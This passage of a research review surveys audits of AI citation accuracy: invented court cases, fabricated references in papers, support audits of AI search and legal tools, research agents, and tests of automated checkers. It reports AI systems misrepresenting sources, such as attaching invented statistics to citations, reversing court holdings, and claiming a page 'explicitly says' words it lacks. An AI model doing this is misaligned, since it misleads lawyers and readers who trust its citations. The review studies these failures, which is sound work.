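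### Invented court cases

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested whether newer models invent fewer court cases. They gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight generations of ChatGPT's default free model, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. They then looked up more than 8,000 case citations in two legal databases, CourtListener and Westlaw. (Their paper also introduces LePhantomCite, a test for automated checkers.)

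The hallucination rate fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release (mid-2024), then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), but the experiment doesn't show what caused it. Newer models cite less famous cases than GPT-3.5 did, which could make mistakes more likely, but the GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases and had the lowest rates. Newer models also put more citations in each document, so a lawyer has more to check even when the rate stays the same.

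Some of the citations that Liu and colleagues counted as hallucinated may be closer to corrupted references. An American case citation gives the volume and page where the decision appears, and they called it hallucinated if that location belonged to a different case from the one named. In their example, a model cited *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* at 995 F.2d 348, which is the location of *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* The model may have given the wrong location for a real case, or it may have invented the case and given it another case's location.

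### Invented references in published papers

The largest audit of published work is Zhao and colleagues' study of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints and working papers, and from PubMed Central, which archives mostly peer-reviewed biomedical articles. The first search left 4.9% of references unmatched. Removing non-academic sources cut that share to 2.33%, extracting the titles again cut it to 1.54%, and a final search in Google Scholar reduced it further.

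After subtracting the baseline, they estimated that by August 2025 language models had invented 0.39% of the references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. The steepest growth began in mid-2024. The increase came mainly from papers with a few unmatched references among many real ones, so a small group of careless authors can't account for it.

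Their estimate for all of 2025 is 146,932 hallucinated references. The data stop in August, so they assumed that the trend continued to December. The estimate also depends heavily on PubMed Central, which contributed almost two-thirds of the August figure and which they scaled up from a 10% sample.

Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, a letter in *The Lancet*, report a far smaller number for biomedicine. They and their colleagues scanned 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026. They checked the 97.1 million references that carried a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed assigns to each paper it indexes. If the identifier led to a different paper from the one described, they searched for the described paper's title in four databases. They classed the reference as a reference error if they found the title and as fabricated if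 they didn't.

The researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, and that the rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers. The researchers also say that paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, and changes in journal indexing may have contributed to the increase.

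The two estimates for PubMed Central differ greatly. Zhao and colleagues' papers have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means roughly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers. The *Lancet* letter gives 51.3 per 10,000 papers for the last quarter of 2025. The letter covers only references with a PubMed identifier, which probably explains much of the gap. A nonexistent paper has no identifier of its own, so this method can find it only if the reference carries another paper's identifier. The researchers estimated that 91% of the references they called fabricated really were, but they did not measure how many they missed, so their count is best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' method covers many more references, but it would overestimate the rate if the baseline has drifted.

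Smaller audits have checked every suspected case by hand. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026) compared 113,588 references from computing-education papers published since 2021 with the digital library of the ACM, a computing society, and picked out 464 suspicious ones to search for manually. They called a reference hallucinated only if it contained information they could show to be false, and they found 30 in 14 papers, all from 2025 or 2026. At the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the largest computing-education conference in the audit, the number of hallucinated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers had at least one.

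The true number is probably higher. Almost 74,000 of the references had no match in the ACM library, presumably in most cases because the works came from other publishers. Denny and colleagues followed up only the 904 that seemed to cite a computing-education venue, so they would have missed an invented article in a psychology journal.

Their work also shows that the reference data can be unreliable. Of 828 references whose listed authors seemed not to match the library's record, 229 were correct in the printed paper and wrong only in the library's data. Another 188 were acceptable variants. An automated audit without access to the printed papers might have counted all of these as mistakes by the citing authors.

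Computational linguistics has seen a similar increase. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found hallucinated references in 20 papers (0.28%) at the field's main conferences in 2024 and in 275 (2.59%) in 2025. Counting methods differ too much to give a precise overall rate, but the audits all show that invented references were rare before 2024 and have multiplied since.

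### Invented works and damaged references

Many of the references that auditors call hallucinated are damaged versions of real ones. In Naser's audit of ten models, only 6.0% of the failures were entirely invented, and 4.7% were only loosely inspired by real works. The proportions vary by model, and for GPT-5-mini the loosely inspired share was 37%. A model with a low failure rate can therefore still have a larger share of failures that a reader cannot repair.

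Audits that compare only titles have the opposite problem. Of the 30 hallucinated references that Denny and colleagues confirmed, 13 were complete inventions and 17 combined a real title with at least some false authors. A title search would find those 17 papers and accept the references. Zhao and colleagues' estimate leaves out most references of this kind, while Naser's strict threshold counts many of them as hallucinated. Measuring how many cited works don't exist requires separate counts for missing works and wrong details, which Hell and colleagues provide.

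None of these audits tested whether the cited works supported the claims, so even a reference with no errors could be poor evidence. Topaz and colleagues say this would take expert review, partly because several papers may validly support the same sentence. Zhao and colleagues believe that citing real works for claims that don't appear in them is more common than citing invented works. Their data can't confirm this because they didn't compare claims with their sources.

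## Audits of whether the source supports the claim

Audits of AI systems that search the web mostly support Zhao and colleagues' suspicion that misused sources outnumber invented ones. The links usually lead to real pages, but those pages commonly fail to back a quarter to a half of the claims they are cited for, and sometimes more.

### How a support audit works

The auditor splits an answer into claims, matches each claim to its citations, opens the sources and grades how well they support the claim. The choices made at each step can change the result.

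In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang treated each sentence as one claim because they knew of no clear linguistic definition of a claim. But a sentence such as "Cats and dogs are common pets" makes two claims, and a page about cats supports only one. Some later auditors therefore split sentences into separate claims.

Matching citations to claims is also uncertain. A citation at the end of a paragraph may cover the whole paragraph or only the last sentence. Onweller and colleagues used a program that applies such a citation to every uncited sentence before it in the passage. If the citation applies only to the last sentence, the program will record failures that a human reader might not.

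The grader can be a person or a judge model. Liu and colleagues' annotators needed about four minutes per answer, which is manageable for a few thousand answers but not for routine testing. Most recent audits use judge models, which have their own error rates.

### Recall, precision and partial support

Auditors usually report two scores:

- Citation recall = claims that their citations fully support ÷ claims that need a citation
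- Citation precision = citations that help support their claim ÷ all citations

Suppose an answer has three sentences and eight citations. Recall is 100% if the citations fully support all three sentences, and precision is 37.5% if only three of the eight citations help support a sentence. A system could get high recall by citing every page it found for every sentence, but its precision would be very low.

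Recall also penalises missing citations. Liu and colleagues hold that every statement about the outside world needs a source, even "The Pope is Catholic", so a claim with no citation lowers recall as much as a claim with a bad one. However, only the bad citation has a grade on the scale.

For recall, Liu and colleagues count a sentence only if its sources together support all of it. For precision, a citation that supports only part of a sentence counts if the sentence's sources together support all of it and no single source does so alone. For example, a sentence might say that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, with one source for each benefit. Neither source supports the whole sentence, but together they do, so both citations count.

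Other auditors could reasonably give partial support half a point. Suppose a chatbot's answer makes ten claims, each with one citation. The sources fully support five claims, partly support three and don't support the other two. If partial support earns nothing, the answer scores 5 out of 10, or 50%. If it earns half a point, the answer scores 5 + (3 × 0.5) = 6.5 out of 10, or 65%.

The convention can also change which system looks better. If a second chatbot's answer has six fully supported claims and four unsupported ones, it scores 60% under either convention. That is higher than the first answer's score when partial support counts for nothing, but lower when partial support counts for half a point. Scores from audits with different conventions can't safely be ranked against each other.

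### The first audits of AI search

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues audited four search engines that wrote answers with citations. They sent each one 1,450 queries, including past Google searches, questions from Reddit and essay topics from an Oxford college's entrance exam. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the generated sentences (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision).

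| Search engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Usefulness rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

The average recall is a little misleading because YouChat often gave no citations. Without YouChat, the average would be 65%. YouChat's precision was much closer to that of the others, so its main problem was missing citations.

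Liu and colleagues found that the engines with less precise citations tended to get higher ratings for usefulness, with a correlation of −0.96 across only four engines. They suggest that copying from web pages raises precision and can make answers less useful. For example, when Bing Chat was asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution that its citations supported but that didn't answer the question.

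The same year, *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) automated the grading with a benchmark, ALCE. It uses a natural language inference model, which is trained to judge whether one text follows from another. A sentence passes the recall test if it follows from all its cited passages joined together. A citation is irrelevant if its passage doesn't support the sentence on its own and the other cited passages are enough to support the sentence without it.

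When ChatGPT was given five retrieved passages per question, its citations adequately supported 73.6% of its sentences on ambiguous factual questions and 51.1% on open-ended questions from Reddit. When it instead answered the factual questions from memory and a program then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence, the share fell to 26.7%, although the answers were nearly as accurate.

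ALCE's yes-or-no grader cannot recognise partial support, which lowers its precision scores. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a case where one passage supports a whole sentence and another supports only its second half. ALCE marks the second citation as redundant, although a careful writer might well include it. ALiiCE splits the sentence into its smallest claims and scores each one. According to *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), researchers have also proposed using general language models as judges instead of inference models.

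Gao and colleagues also found that automatic recall overstated the improvement when it was used both to select answers and to grade them. They had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On the factual questions they sampled for human grading, automatic recall rose from 75.3% to 83.9%, while recall as judged by people rose about half as much, from 74.7% to 79.3%.

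### Medical, legal and news answers

SourceCheckup, a program by Wu and colleagues (2025), splits medical answers into statements and uses a language model to check them against the cited sources. They ran it on seven models with 800 questions, which produced about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one. *When fluency outpaces provenance* concludes that a valid link doesn't guarantee a fully supported answer, even when the model retrieves its sources.

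Failure rates per answer are usually much higher than failure rates per claim. If each claim had an independent 10% chance of failing, an answer with ten claims would have a 65% chance of containing at least one failure (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A long answer can therefore look worse than a short one even if its individual citations are equally good.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) graded whole answers from three commercial legal research tools that retrieve legal documents. They wrote or collected 202 legal queries and registered them publicly before testing the tools. The largest group consisted of ordinary research questions that lawyers ask. Other queries asked about recently changed law, contained a false premise, or asked for a simple fact such as who wrote an opinion.

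The researchers first graded whether each answer was correct, then sorted the correct answers into three groups. An answer was *grounded* if valid sources supported its key claims, *ungrounded* if those claims had no citation, and *misgrounded* if it misrepresented its source or cited an inapplicable one. For example, an answer that says there is a right to same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, would be correct but misgrounded.

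An answer counted as hallucinated if it was incorrect or cited a source that didn't support its claim. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on a little over one in six queries, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on one in three. Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to contain an error. All three tools have probably changed since the tests in spring 2024.

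These rates combine false answers with correct answers that have bad citations, so they don't show how common misgrounding is. The examples do show what can go wrong when the cited case is real:

- Westlaw said that the Supreme Court in *Robers v. United States* had counted the return of collateral as a return of part of the loan money. The Court had held the opposite. This is a distortion, and in three more of the ten Westlaw errors that the study describes, the tool also reversed a court's holding.
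- Westlaw presented a policy announced by the defendant in *Bragg v. Linden Research* as the court's own position. The words were in the opinion, but the court was only describing what the company had said.
- Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*, without mentioning that the court in that case had struck the law down.

A lawyer who checked only whether these cases existed would have accepted all three citations. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh and colleagues say this could be true only in the sense that the links led to real documents.

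The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants* in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. They found serious sourcing problems in 31% of the answers. The rate was 72% for Gemini and below 25% for each of the other assistants. The category includes missing, misleading and incorrect attributions, so, like citation recall, it mixes bad citations with absent ones.

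### Research agents

DeepResearch Bench (Du and colleagues, 2025) is a common test for deep research agents, with 100 research tasks in Chinese and English. To measure citation quality, it pairs each cited statement with its link, and a judge model checks whether the page supports the statement. The benchmark reports the share of pairs that pass and the average number of supported pairs per report. The share is a form of citation precision, so uncited claims do not lower it.

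*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured citation recall on 20 of these tasks for the three open-source systems that ranked highest on the benchmark in May 2026. Recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. But TrajectoryKit's reports scored about as well as MS-Agent's for general quality, so a report's quality score is a poor guide to whether its citations support its claims.

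Each system is a team of agents. Searchers find and condense web pages, researchers write notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. A fact can lose its citation or change its meaning at any handover. The method traces an error to its origin by starting with a faulty sentence in the report and checking whether the agent that wrote it followed its inputs. If so, the method repeats the check on the agent that supplied those inputs.

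Hirsch and colleagues sorted the mistakes into four types:

| Type of mistake | What the agent did | Closest failure on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Wrote something its inputs don't fully support | Silent source, partial support or distortion, if it has a citation |
| Uncited input reliance | Used information that arrived without a citation | Depends on what the final report cites, if anything |
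| Uncited output | Dropped the citation | None, because there is no citation to grade |
| Insufficient citations | Cited only some of the sources it needed | Partial support or misattribution |

Hallucinations made up about 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, and the other three types made up the rest. In MS-Agent, hallucinations were about 11% of errors, and some citations pointed to the system's internal notes instead of to web pages. In TrajectoryKit, hallucinations were 95% of errors. It repeatedly cited silent sources, attaching precise, invented statistics to sources that didn't contain them. Hirsch and colleagues think TrajectoryKit's errors probably differed because it ran on a much smaller model than the other two systems' orchestrators did, although they didn't test the same system with different models.

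The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, even though it made mistakes in only 30.9% of its sampled sentences, compared with 70.8% for the researcher agents. Many of the researchers' mistakes presumably never reached the report. The method also works backwards and stops at the first fault it finds, so when the orchestrator mishandles a note that was already wrong, the error is counted as the orchestrator's.

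Agents made the fewest mistakes when they condensed one document at a time. MS-Agent's summaries of single pages had mistakes in 0.9% of sampled sentences, while AI-Q's summaries of all the pages it found for a query had mistakes in 62.0%. The systems used different models, so the gap isn't entirely due to the number of documents. But AI-Q's extracts from single pages had an error rate of only 3.8%.

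This suggested two changes to AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator extracts from the original pages in place of the researchers' notes, and the other told it not to use information without citations. Each change, tested separately on 50 tasks, raised recall from about 64.5% to just under 70%. Precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the extracts and to 91.0% with the instruction. The recall scores have standard errors of three to four points, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger than five points.

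Onweller and colleagues found more evidence that handling many sources is difficult. They varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two models could make before writing a report. As the number of calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations that passed their fact check fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. At every setting, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were on topic.

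The direction is plausible, but I would not read much into the exact figures. -

### How often people misquote their sources

Reviews of medical journals provide a human baseline. In this literature, a quotation is any statement attributed to a source, and auditors check it against the cited paper. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, pooled 28 studies and estimated that 25.4% of quotations contained an error. The table compares this estimate with their 2025 update.

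| Review | Studies in main analysis | Any error | Major errors | Minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jergas and Baethge, 2015 | 28 | 25.4% | 11.9% | 11.5% |
| Baethge and Jergas, 2025 | 46 | 16.9% | 8.0% | 7.8% |

The drop comes mostly from a change in the denominator, not from authors taking more care. Many studies report how many references they checked, but authors cite each reference 1.56 times on average. If auditors find 25 errors among 100 references, the rate is 25% per reference but 16% per quotation, because there are about 156 quotations. Mogull (2017) had already found in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* that counting per quotation lowers the estimate. When Baethge and Jergas applied their newer method to the 28 older studies, the rate was 17.0%, almost the same as in the update.

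Major errors are roughly those in which the source doesn't support the claim at all. In one example, authors wrote that people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have an intact immediate memory span, but the sources they cited never mentioned the condition. Minor errors include small mistakes in a figure. The categories sort errors by severity, so a claim that reverses the source's finding and a claim about a subject the source never mentions can both be major errors.

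AI systems are best compared with people on citation precision, because the medical auditors checked existing citations and did not look for claims that lacked one. By that measure, some AI systems do about as well as people. AI-Q had a precision of 87.6%, so about 12% of its citations failed, although its test may have been more lenient than the medical audits, which counted small errors and citations to second-hand sources. Between 23% and 61% of the commercial models' citations failed Onweller and colleagues' stricter fact check. Human error rates also vary widely, and Baethge and Jergas estimate that a new study could find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%.

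### How well graders agree

Agreement between graders limits how exact any of these rates can be. Researchers often measure it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In Magesh and colleagues' study, a second grader agreed with the original label on 85.4% of 48 answers. The kappa was 0.77, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 37% of the answers.

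Agreement between raters was similar in other audits. Kappa averaged 0.73 in the seven medical studies that reported it, and was 0.71 for the people who checked 50 sentences for Hirsch and colleagues. Their automated method matched the final human labels on 76% of those sentences, so its breakdown by type of error is approximate. Liu and colleagues' annotators agreed 94.6% of the time on whether a sentence needed a citation, but only 82.0% on whether a citation supported it.

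None of these studies reports agreement on partial support separately, but there are signs that it is lower. Baethge and Jergas note that graders may agree better on major errors than on minor ones. In ALCE, the automatic grader agreed fairly well with people on recall, which measures whether the sources fully support a sentence (κ = 0.70). Agreement was lower on precision (κ = 0.53), where people could also answer "partially supports" but the automatic grader could not. Some of that gap reflects the automatic grader's limits rather than any difficulty people had in recognising partial support.

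### Which failures remain when the pages are real

Onweller and colleagues' three checks come closest to a breakdown by grade. Subtracting each pass rate from the previous one gives the share of citations that first fail at each check, assuming that citations that pass the fact check also pass the other two.

| Model | Link doesn't open | Page is off topic | Page is on topic but fails the fact check | Passes all checks |
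|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.3% | 3.0% | 18.9% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.7% | 6.0% | 33.5% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 6.3% | 46.0% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.9% | 13.4% | 32.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.7% | 11.9% | 48.5% | 38.9% |

For each of the 11 commercial models, 63% to 88% of failures were on-topic pages that didn't pass the fact check. Irrelevant sources were less common, and dead links, which include real pages that blocked the program, were rarer still. So when a system retrieves real pages, a bad citation typically points to a page on the right topic. That page may not address the claim, or may support only part of it. The system may also have distorted what the page says, or cited it instead of another page on the same topic that supports the claim.

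The audits are much less informative about how common each of those four is. TrajectoryKit's invented statistics are cases of silent sources, and the reversed court holdings are distortions, but the legal examples were chosen to illustrate errors, not to measure how often they occur. Onweller and colleagues' pass-or-fail fact check doesn't distinguish among the four.

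## Tests of automated checkers on planted errors

Audits of real citations find only the errors already present, and graders must classify each one. Researchers who want to compare degrees of citation failure can plant the errors themselves. They take citations they believe to be sound, introduce one known kind of error into some of them, and give the mixture to a checker, usually a language model. The catch rate is the share of altered citations that the checker flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound citations that it flags, and it matters just as much, because a checker that flagged every citation would catch every error.

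The method makes for a clean comparison, but its results carry over to natural errors only as far as the planted ones resemble them.

### The right case and the wrong page

*Is this Citation on Point?*, by Apurv Verma, applies the method to US case law. Verma took 2,064 citations from court opinions and 442 from legal briefs, all of them offered as direct support for a legal claim, and planted errors at three levels of difficulty:

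- Easy errors replace the cited case with one from an unrelated document.
- Medium errors replace it with another case cited earlier in the same document, which usually concerns related law. Only the court opinions had enough surrounding text for this.
- Hard errors keep the case and change only the pinpoint, for example from page 105 to page 112.

The model read the paragraph and the cited text, answered yes or no to whether the source supported the claim, and gave a reason. If the citation gave a page number, the model saw only that page. An easy error looks like an irrelevant source to a checker that doesn't know the original citation, and a hard error looks like a silent source.

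Verma tested 14 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They caught 93% to 100% of the easy errors and 74% to 93% of the medium ones, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong page numbers in court opinions and 52% to 83% of those in briefs. The table gives results for five of the configurations on court opinions.

| Model | Unrelated case caught | Case from same opinion caught | Wrong page caught | Sound citations flagged |
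|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 87.5% | 55.5% | 11.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |

GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages, largely because it rejected many citations, including a third of the sound ones. Opus 4.6 rarely raised a false alarm but accepted almost two-thirds of the wrong pages. Extended reasoning raised GPT-5.4's catch rate for wrong pages from 48.5% to 59.8% and slightly lowered its false alarms, so it made the model better at telling wrong pages from correct ones, not just more likely to reject citations.

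Verma suggests that wrong pages are easier to spot in briefs because briefs make narrower claims, but did not test this. The briefs contained at most 145 pinpoint citations, so differences of a few points between models on the briefs mean little.

### Topical overlap mistaken for support

Verma read GPT-5's reasons for accepting wrong pages and found that the model tended to treat a shared topic as support. In one example, a court had cited a case about Donald Trump's casinos for the rule that "statements must be analyzed in context". The rule is on page 364, but the planted error pointed to page 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and claimed that the page "explicitly says" something very close to the rule.

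In about two-thirds of the misses, GPT-5's explanation similarly referred to words that weren't on the page. The model may have attributed to the page what it had learned about well-known cases in training, though Verma didn't test this. A lawyer who relied on such an explanation would be worse off than one who got only a "yes". When the paragraph quoted the case directly, the quotation was missing from the page in 92% of the errors that GPT-5 accepted, so a simple text search would have exposed most of these errors.

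Verma then told the models to check that quoted words appeared on the page and to reject pages that were merely on the right topic. In court opinions, catch rates for wrong pages rose by 10 to 28 percentage points and false-alarm rates by 1 to 25. Verma concludes that the instructions made models more suspicious in general, not more selective. That fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose false-alarm rate tripled to 36.4%, but not Opus 4.6, whose catch rate rose by 15 points while its false-alarm rate rose by only 1. For 13 of the 14 configurations, the catch rate rose by more than the false-alarm rate.

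Some of the planted errors may not have been errors, because a judge can state the same rule on several pages. Three legal analysts labelled a small sample, and their labels matched the intended ones 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. So the true catch rates could be somewhat higher, though the missing quotations suggest that most misses were real.

### Five kinds of legal error

Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a set of 1,300 short texts, to test whether AI systems could catch citation errors. Of these texts, 1,000 are excerpts from federal appeals briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers could have used ChatGPT, and the researchers planted errors in half of them. The other 300 are language models' accounts of what a court decided. The researchers checked these by hand and found that only 42 were right.

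Unlike Verma's models, which received the cited text, the models in this test had to find it. They could search CourtListener and the web and read opinions, with up to 30 steps per excerpt. The table shows the results for two of them.

| Error | How the researchers made it | Closest grade | GPT-5 catch rate | Gemini 2.5 Flash catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | Invented a series of law reports, with random volume and page numbers | Fabricated source | 100% | 100% |
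| Mismatched name | Swapped in another real case's name or location | Corrupted reference | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong pinpoint | Changed the page to an earlier one in the same case | Corrupted reference, or a silent source if only that page counts | 52.8% | 18.9% |
| Misquotation | Replaced one or two quoted words with synonyms | Mild distortion | 95.2% | 78.6% |
| Misrepresented content | Changed the meaning of the stated holding, or used a model's wrong account of one | Distortion or silent source | 83.2% | 60.3% |

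Liu and colleagues conclude that misrepresented content is the hardest type for every system, but both of these models did much worse on pinpoints.

Across all five types, GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors, compared with 58.2% when it had no tools. Its F1 score was only 55.0%. F1 combines the catch rate, which researchers also call recall, with precision, which here means the share of flags that are correct:

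F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

GPT-5 had a precision of 40.8% and a recall of 84.4%, so its F1 was 2 × 0.408 × 0.844 ÷ (0.408 + 0.844) = 0.550. F1 is closer to the lower of the two figures, so a checker can't make up for frequent false alarms by catching every error. For every 100 planted errors, GPT-5 would correctly flag about 84 and raise about 122 false alarms.

The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the newer Opus 4.8. It caught fewer errors (62.8%), but its precision was 76.1%, with about 20 false alarms for every 100 planted errors. Its F1 score of 68.8% was the best. It caught 66.4% of the misrepresented content. A court clerk with little time might prefer Claude Code because it raises fewer false alarms, while a lawyer about to sign a brief might prefer GPT-5 because it misses fewer errors.

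### Why misrepresentation looks easier in one test

GPT-5 caught 83.2% of the misrepresented content in LePhantomCite but only 55.5% of the wrong page citations in Verma's court opinions. In both tests the cited case is real, and the problem is what the citation is said to support. Verma changed only the cited page, so the claim was still true of the case and the model had to notice that the page didn't contain it. For LePhantomCite, Liu and colleagues made the claim itself false, so a model could contradict it using almost any part of the opinion that discussed the issue.

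The models' accounts of cases probably made the task easier too. They make up 258 of the 416 examples of misrepresented content in LePhantomCite, and some may get the entire subject of the case wrong. In that part of the test, a checker that flagged everything would be right 86% of the time. GPT-5 also had up to 30 steps to read and search, while Verma's models gave one answer about one text.

GPT-5 caught wrong page numbers at similar rates in the two tests, 52.8% and 55.5%, but the misses had partly different causes. Verma's models had the page and misjudged it. In LePhantomCite, 19.9% of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, so the agents sometimes had nothing to check the cited page number against. Better reasoning would help with misjudged pages, and better access to legal databases would help with missing text and page numbers.

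### Invented and damaged references

Checkers of bibliographies have a simpler task, because they only have to check that each reference exists. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) built 14 types of faulty reference, mostly by altering real ones, and asked 12 language models to judge them without looking anything up. Most models caught nearly all of the crudest errors, such as placeholder author names. They did worst on real titles with another paper's authors and on titles that were wrong by a word or two. Catching these errors requires exact knowledge of the publication record, which models working from memory often have only approximately.

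False-alarm rates ranged from 5.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 70.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught the most errors, 91.6%, and flagged 16.1% of the sound references. More than half of the references in the test were faulty, but Kim and colleagues take 2% as a realistic rate for a conference. At that rate, 1,000 references would include 20 faulty ones, and Sonnet 4.6 would flag about 18 of them along with about 158 of the 980 sound ones. Each flag is a potential accusation against an author, and only about one in ten would be correct.

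Models that could search databases caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. Sonnet 4.6's false-alarm rate more than tripled, to 43.1%, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database didn't list it. A two-stage checker first runs a rule-based program and passes only the uncertain references to a language model. With Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, it caught 99.0% of errors and flagged 3.7% of sound references. If 2% of references were faulty, about one in three of its flags would be correct. The researchers developed the program alongside the test, so they treat these results as an upper bound.

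The exact rates are also unstable, though the ranking of the models changed much less. On the same test, Opus 4.7 flagged 7.2% of sound references in May 2026 and 15.4% in September. Changing the wording of the prompt moved models' false-alarm rates by 10 to 37 percentage points.

The ranking of checkers also depends on whether a reference that cites a real work with wrong details counts as a hallucination. Four of the 14 types are of this kind. If flagging them counts as a false accusation, the rule-based program alone beats the two-stage system. Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) avoid the choice by having checkers label each reference as exact, minor or major. Their test of 982 physics citations includes both slightly altered and wholly fabricated references.

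In *CITEANCHOR*, Tong, Nie and Zhang (2026) ask instead whether a reader could still find the cited work. Of 423 faulty references from real manuscripts, 252 were recoverable, meaning they pointed to one identifiable source, and 171 were not. In 73% of the recoverable references, only the authors were wrong. The recoverable references roughly match the scale's category of corrupted references. The unrecoverable ones are mostly fabricated sources, although some could be real works described too badly to identify.

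Tong and colleagues' checker looks up each field separately before judging the whole reference. In the full set of manuscripts, GPT-5.6 Luna caught 25.7% of the faulty references without looking anything up and 80.9% inside the checker. Each version also flagged 54 of the 2,889 sound references. A harder test required the system to catch the error and then either name the right work or correctly report that it couldn't identify one. The checker did this for 74.7% of the 423 references, compared with 58.4% for the same model with ordinary web search.

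### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

Tong and colleagues took the faulty references they sorted from *CiteAudit*, in which Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the same checkers on planted and natural errors. The planted set has 2,500 faulty references, made by altering titles, authors, venues, years and identifiers, and the natural set has 467 collected from manuscripts. Each set also has its own sound references.

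| Checker | Planted errors caught | Sound references flagged, planted set | Natural errors caught | Sound references flagged, natural set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.2% | 75.2% | 14.3% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 17.4% | 72.4% | 47.0% |
| CiteAudit's own system | 97.1% | 3.8% | 95.1% | 5.2% |

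Shi and colleagues argue that planted and natural errors are alike, mainly because GPTZero, a commercial detection tool, caught 72% of each. This is weak evidence, because a checker can catch the same share of two quite different sets of errors. Other models' catch rates also fell sharply on the natural set, with Llama 3.3's dropping from 43.5% to 17.8%.

False alarms changed even more. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 sound references in the planted set but 1,379 of the 2,889 in the natural set. This may be because the planted set was built from clean bibliographic records, while the natural set came from manuscripts with missing or untidy details. That wouldn't explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5's false-alarm rate fell in the natural set. Planted-error tests that start from clean records can therefore be a poor guide to how many false alarms a checker will raise in practice.

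Natural errors can also be easier to catch than planted ones. In Kim and colleagues' sample of 108 references from published papers, most had several defects, while references with planted errors usually had one. A checker needs to notice only one defect to flag a reference. But this depends on the sample, since most of Tong and colleagues' recoverable references were wrong only about the authors.

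LePhantomCite probably makes fabricated cases too easy to spot. It cites its nonexistent cases to series of law reports that don't exist, whereas a chatbot inventing a case is more likely to cite a real series and a believable volume number. The perfect catch rates for this grade are therefore best read as results for crude fabrications.

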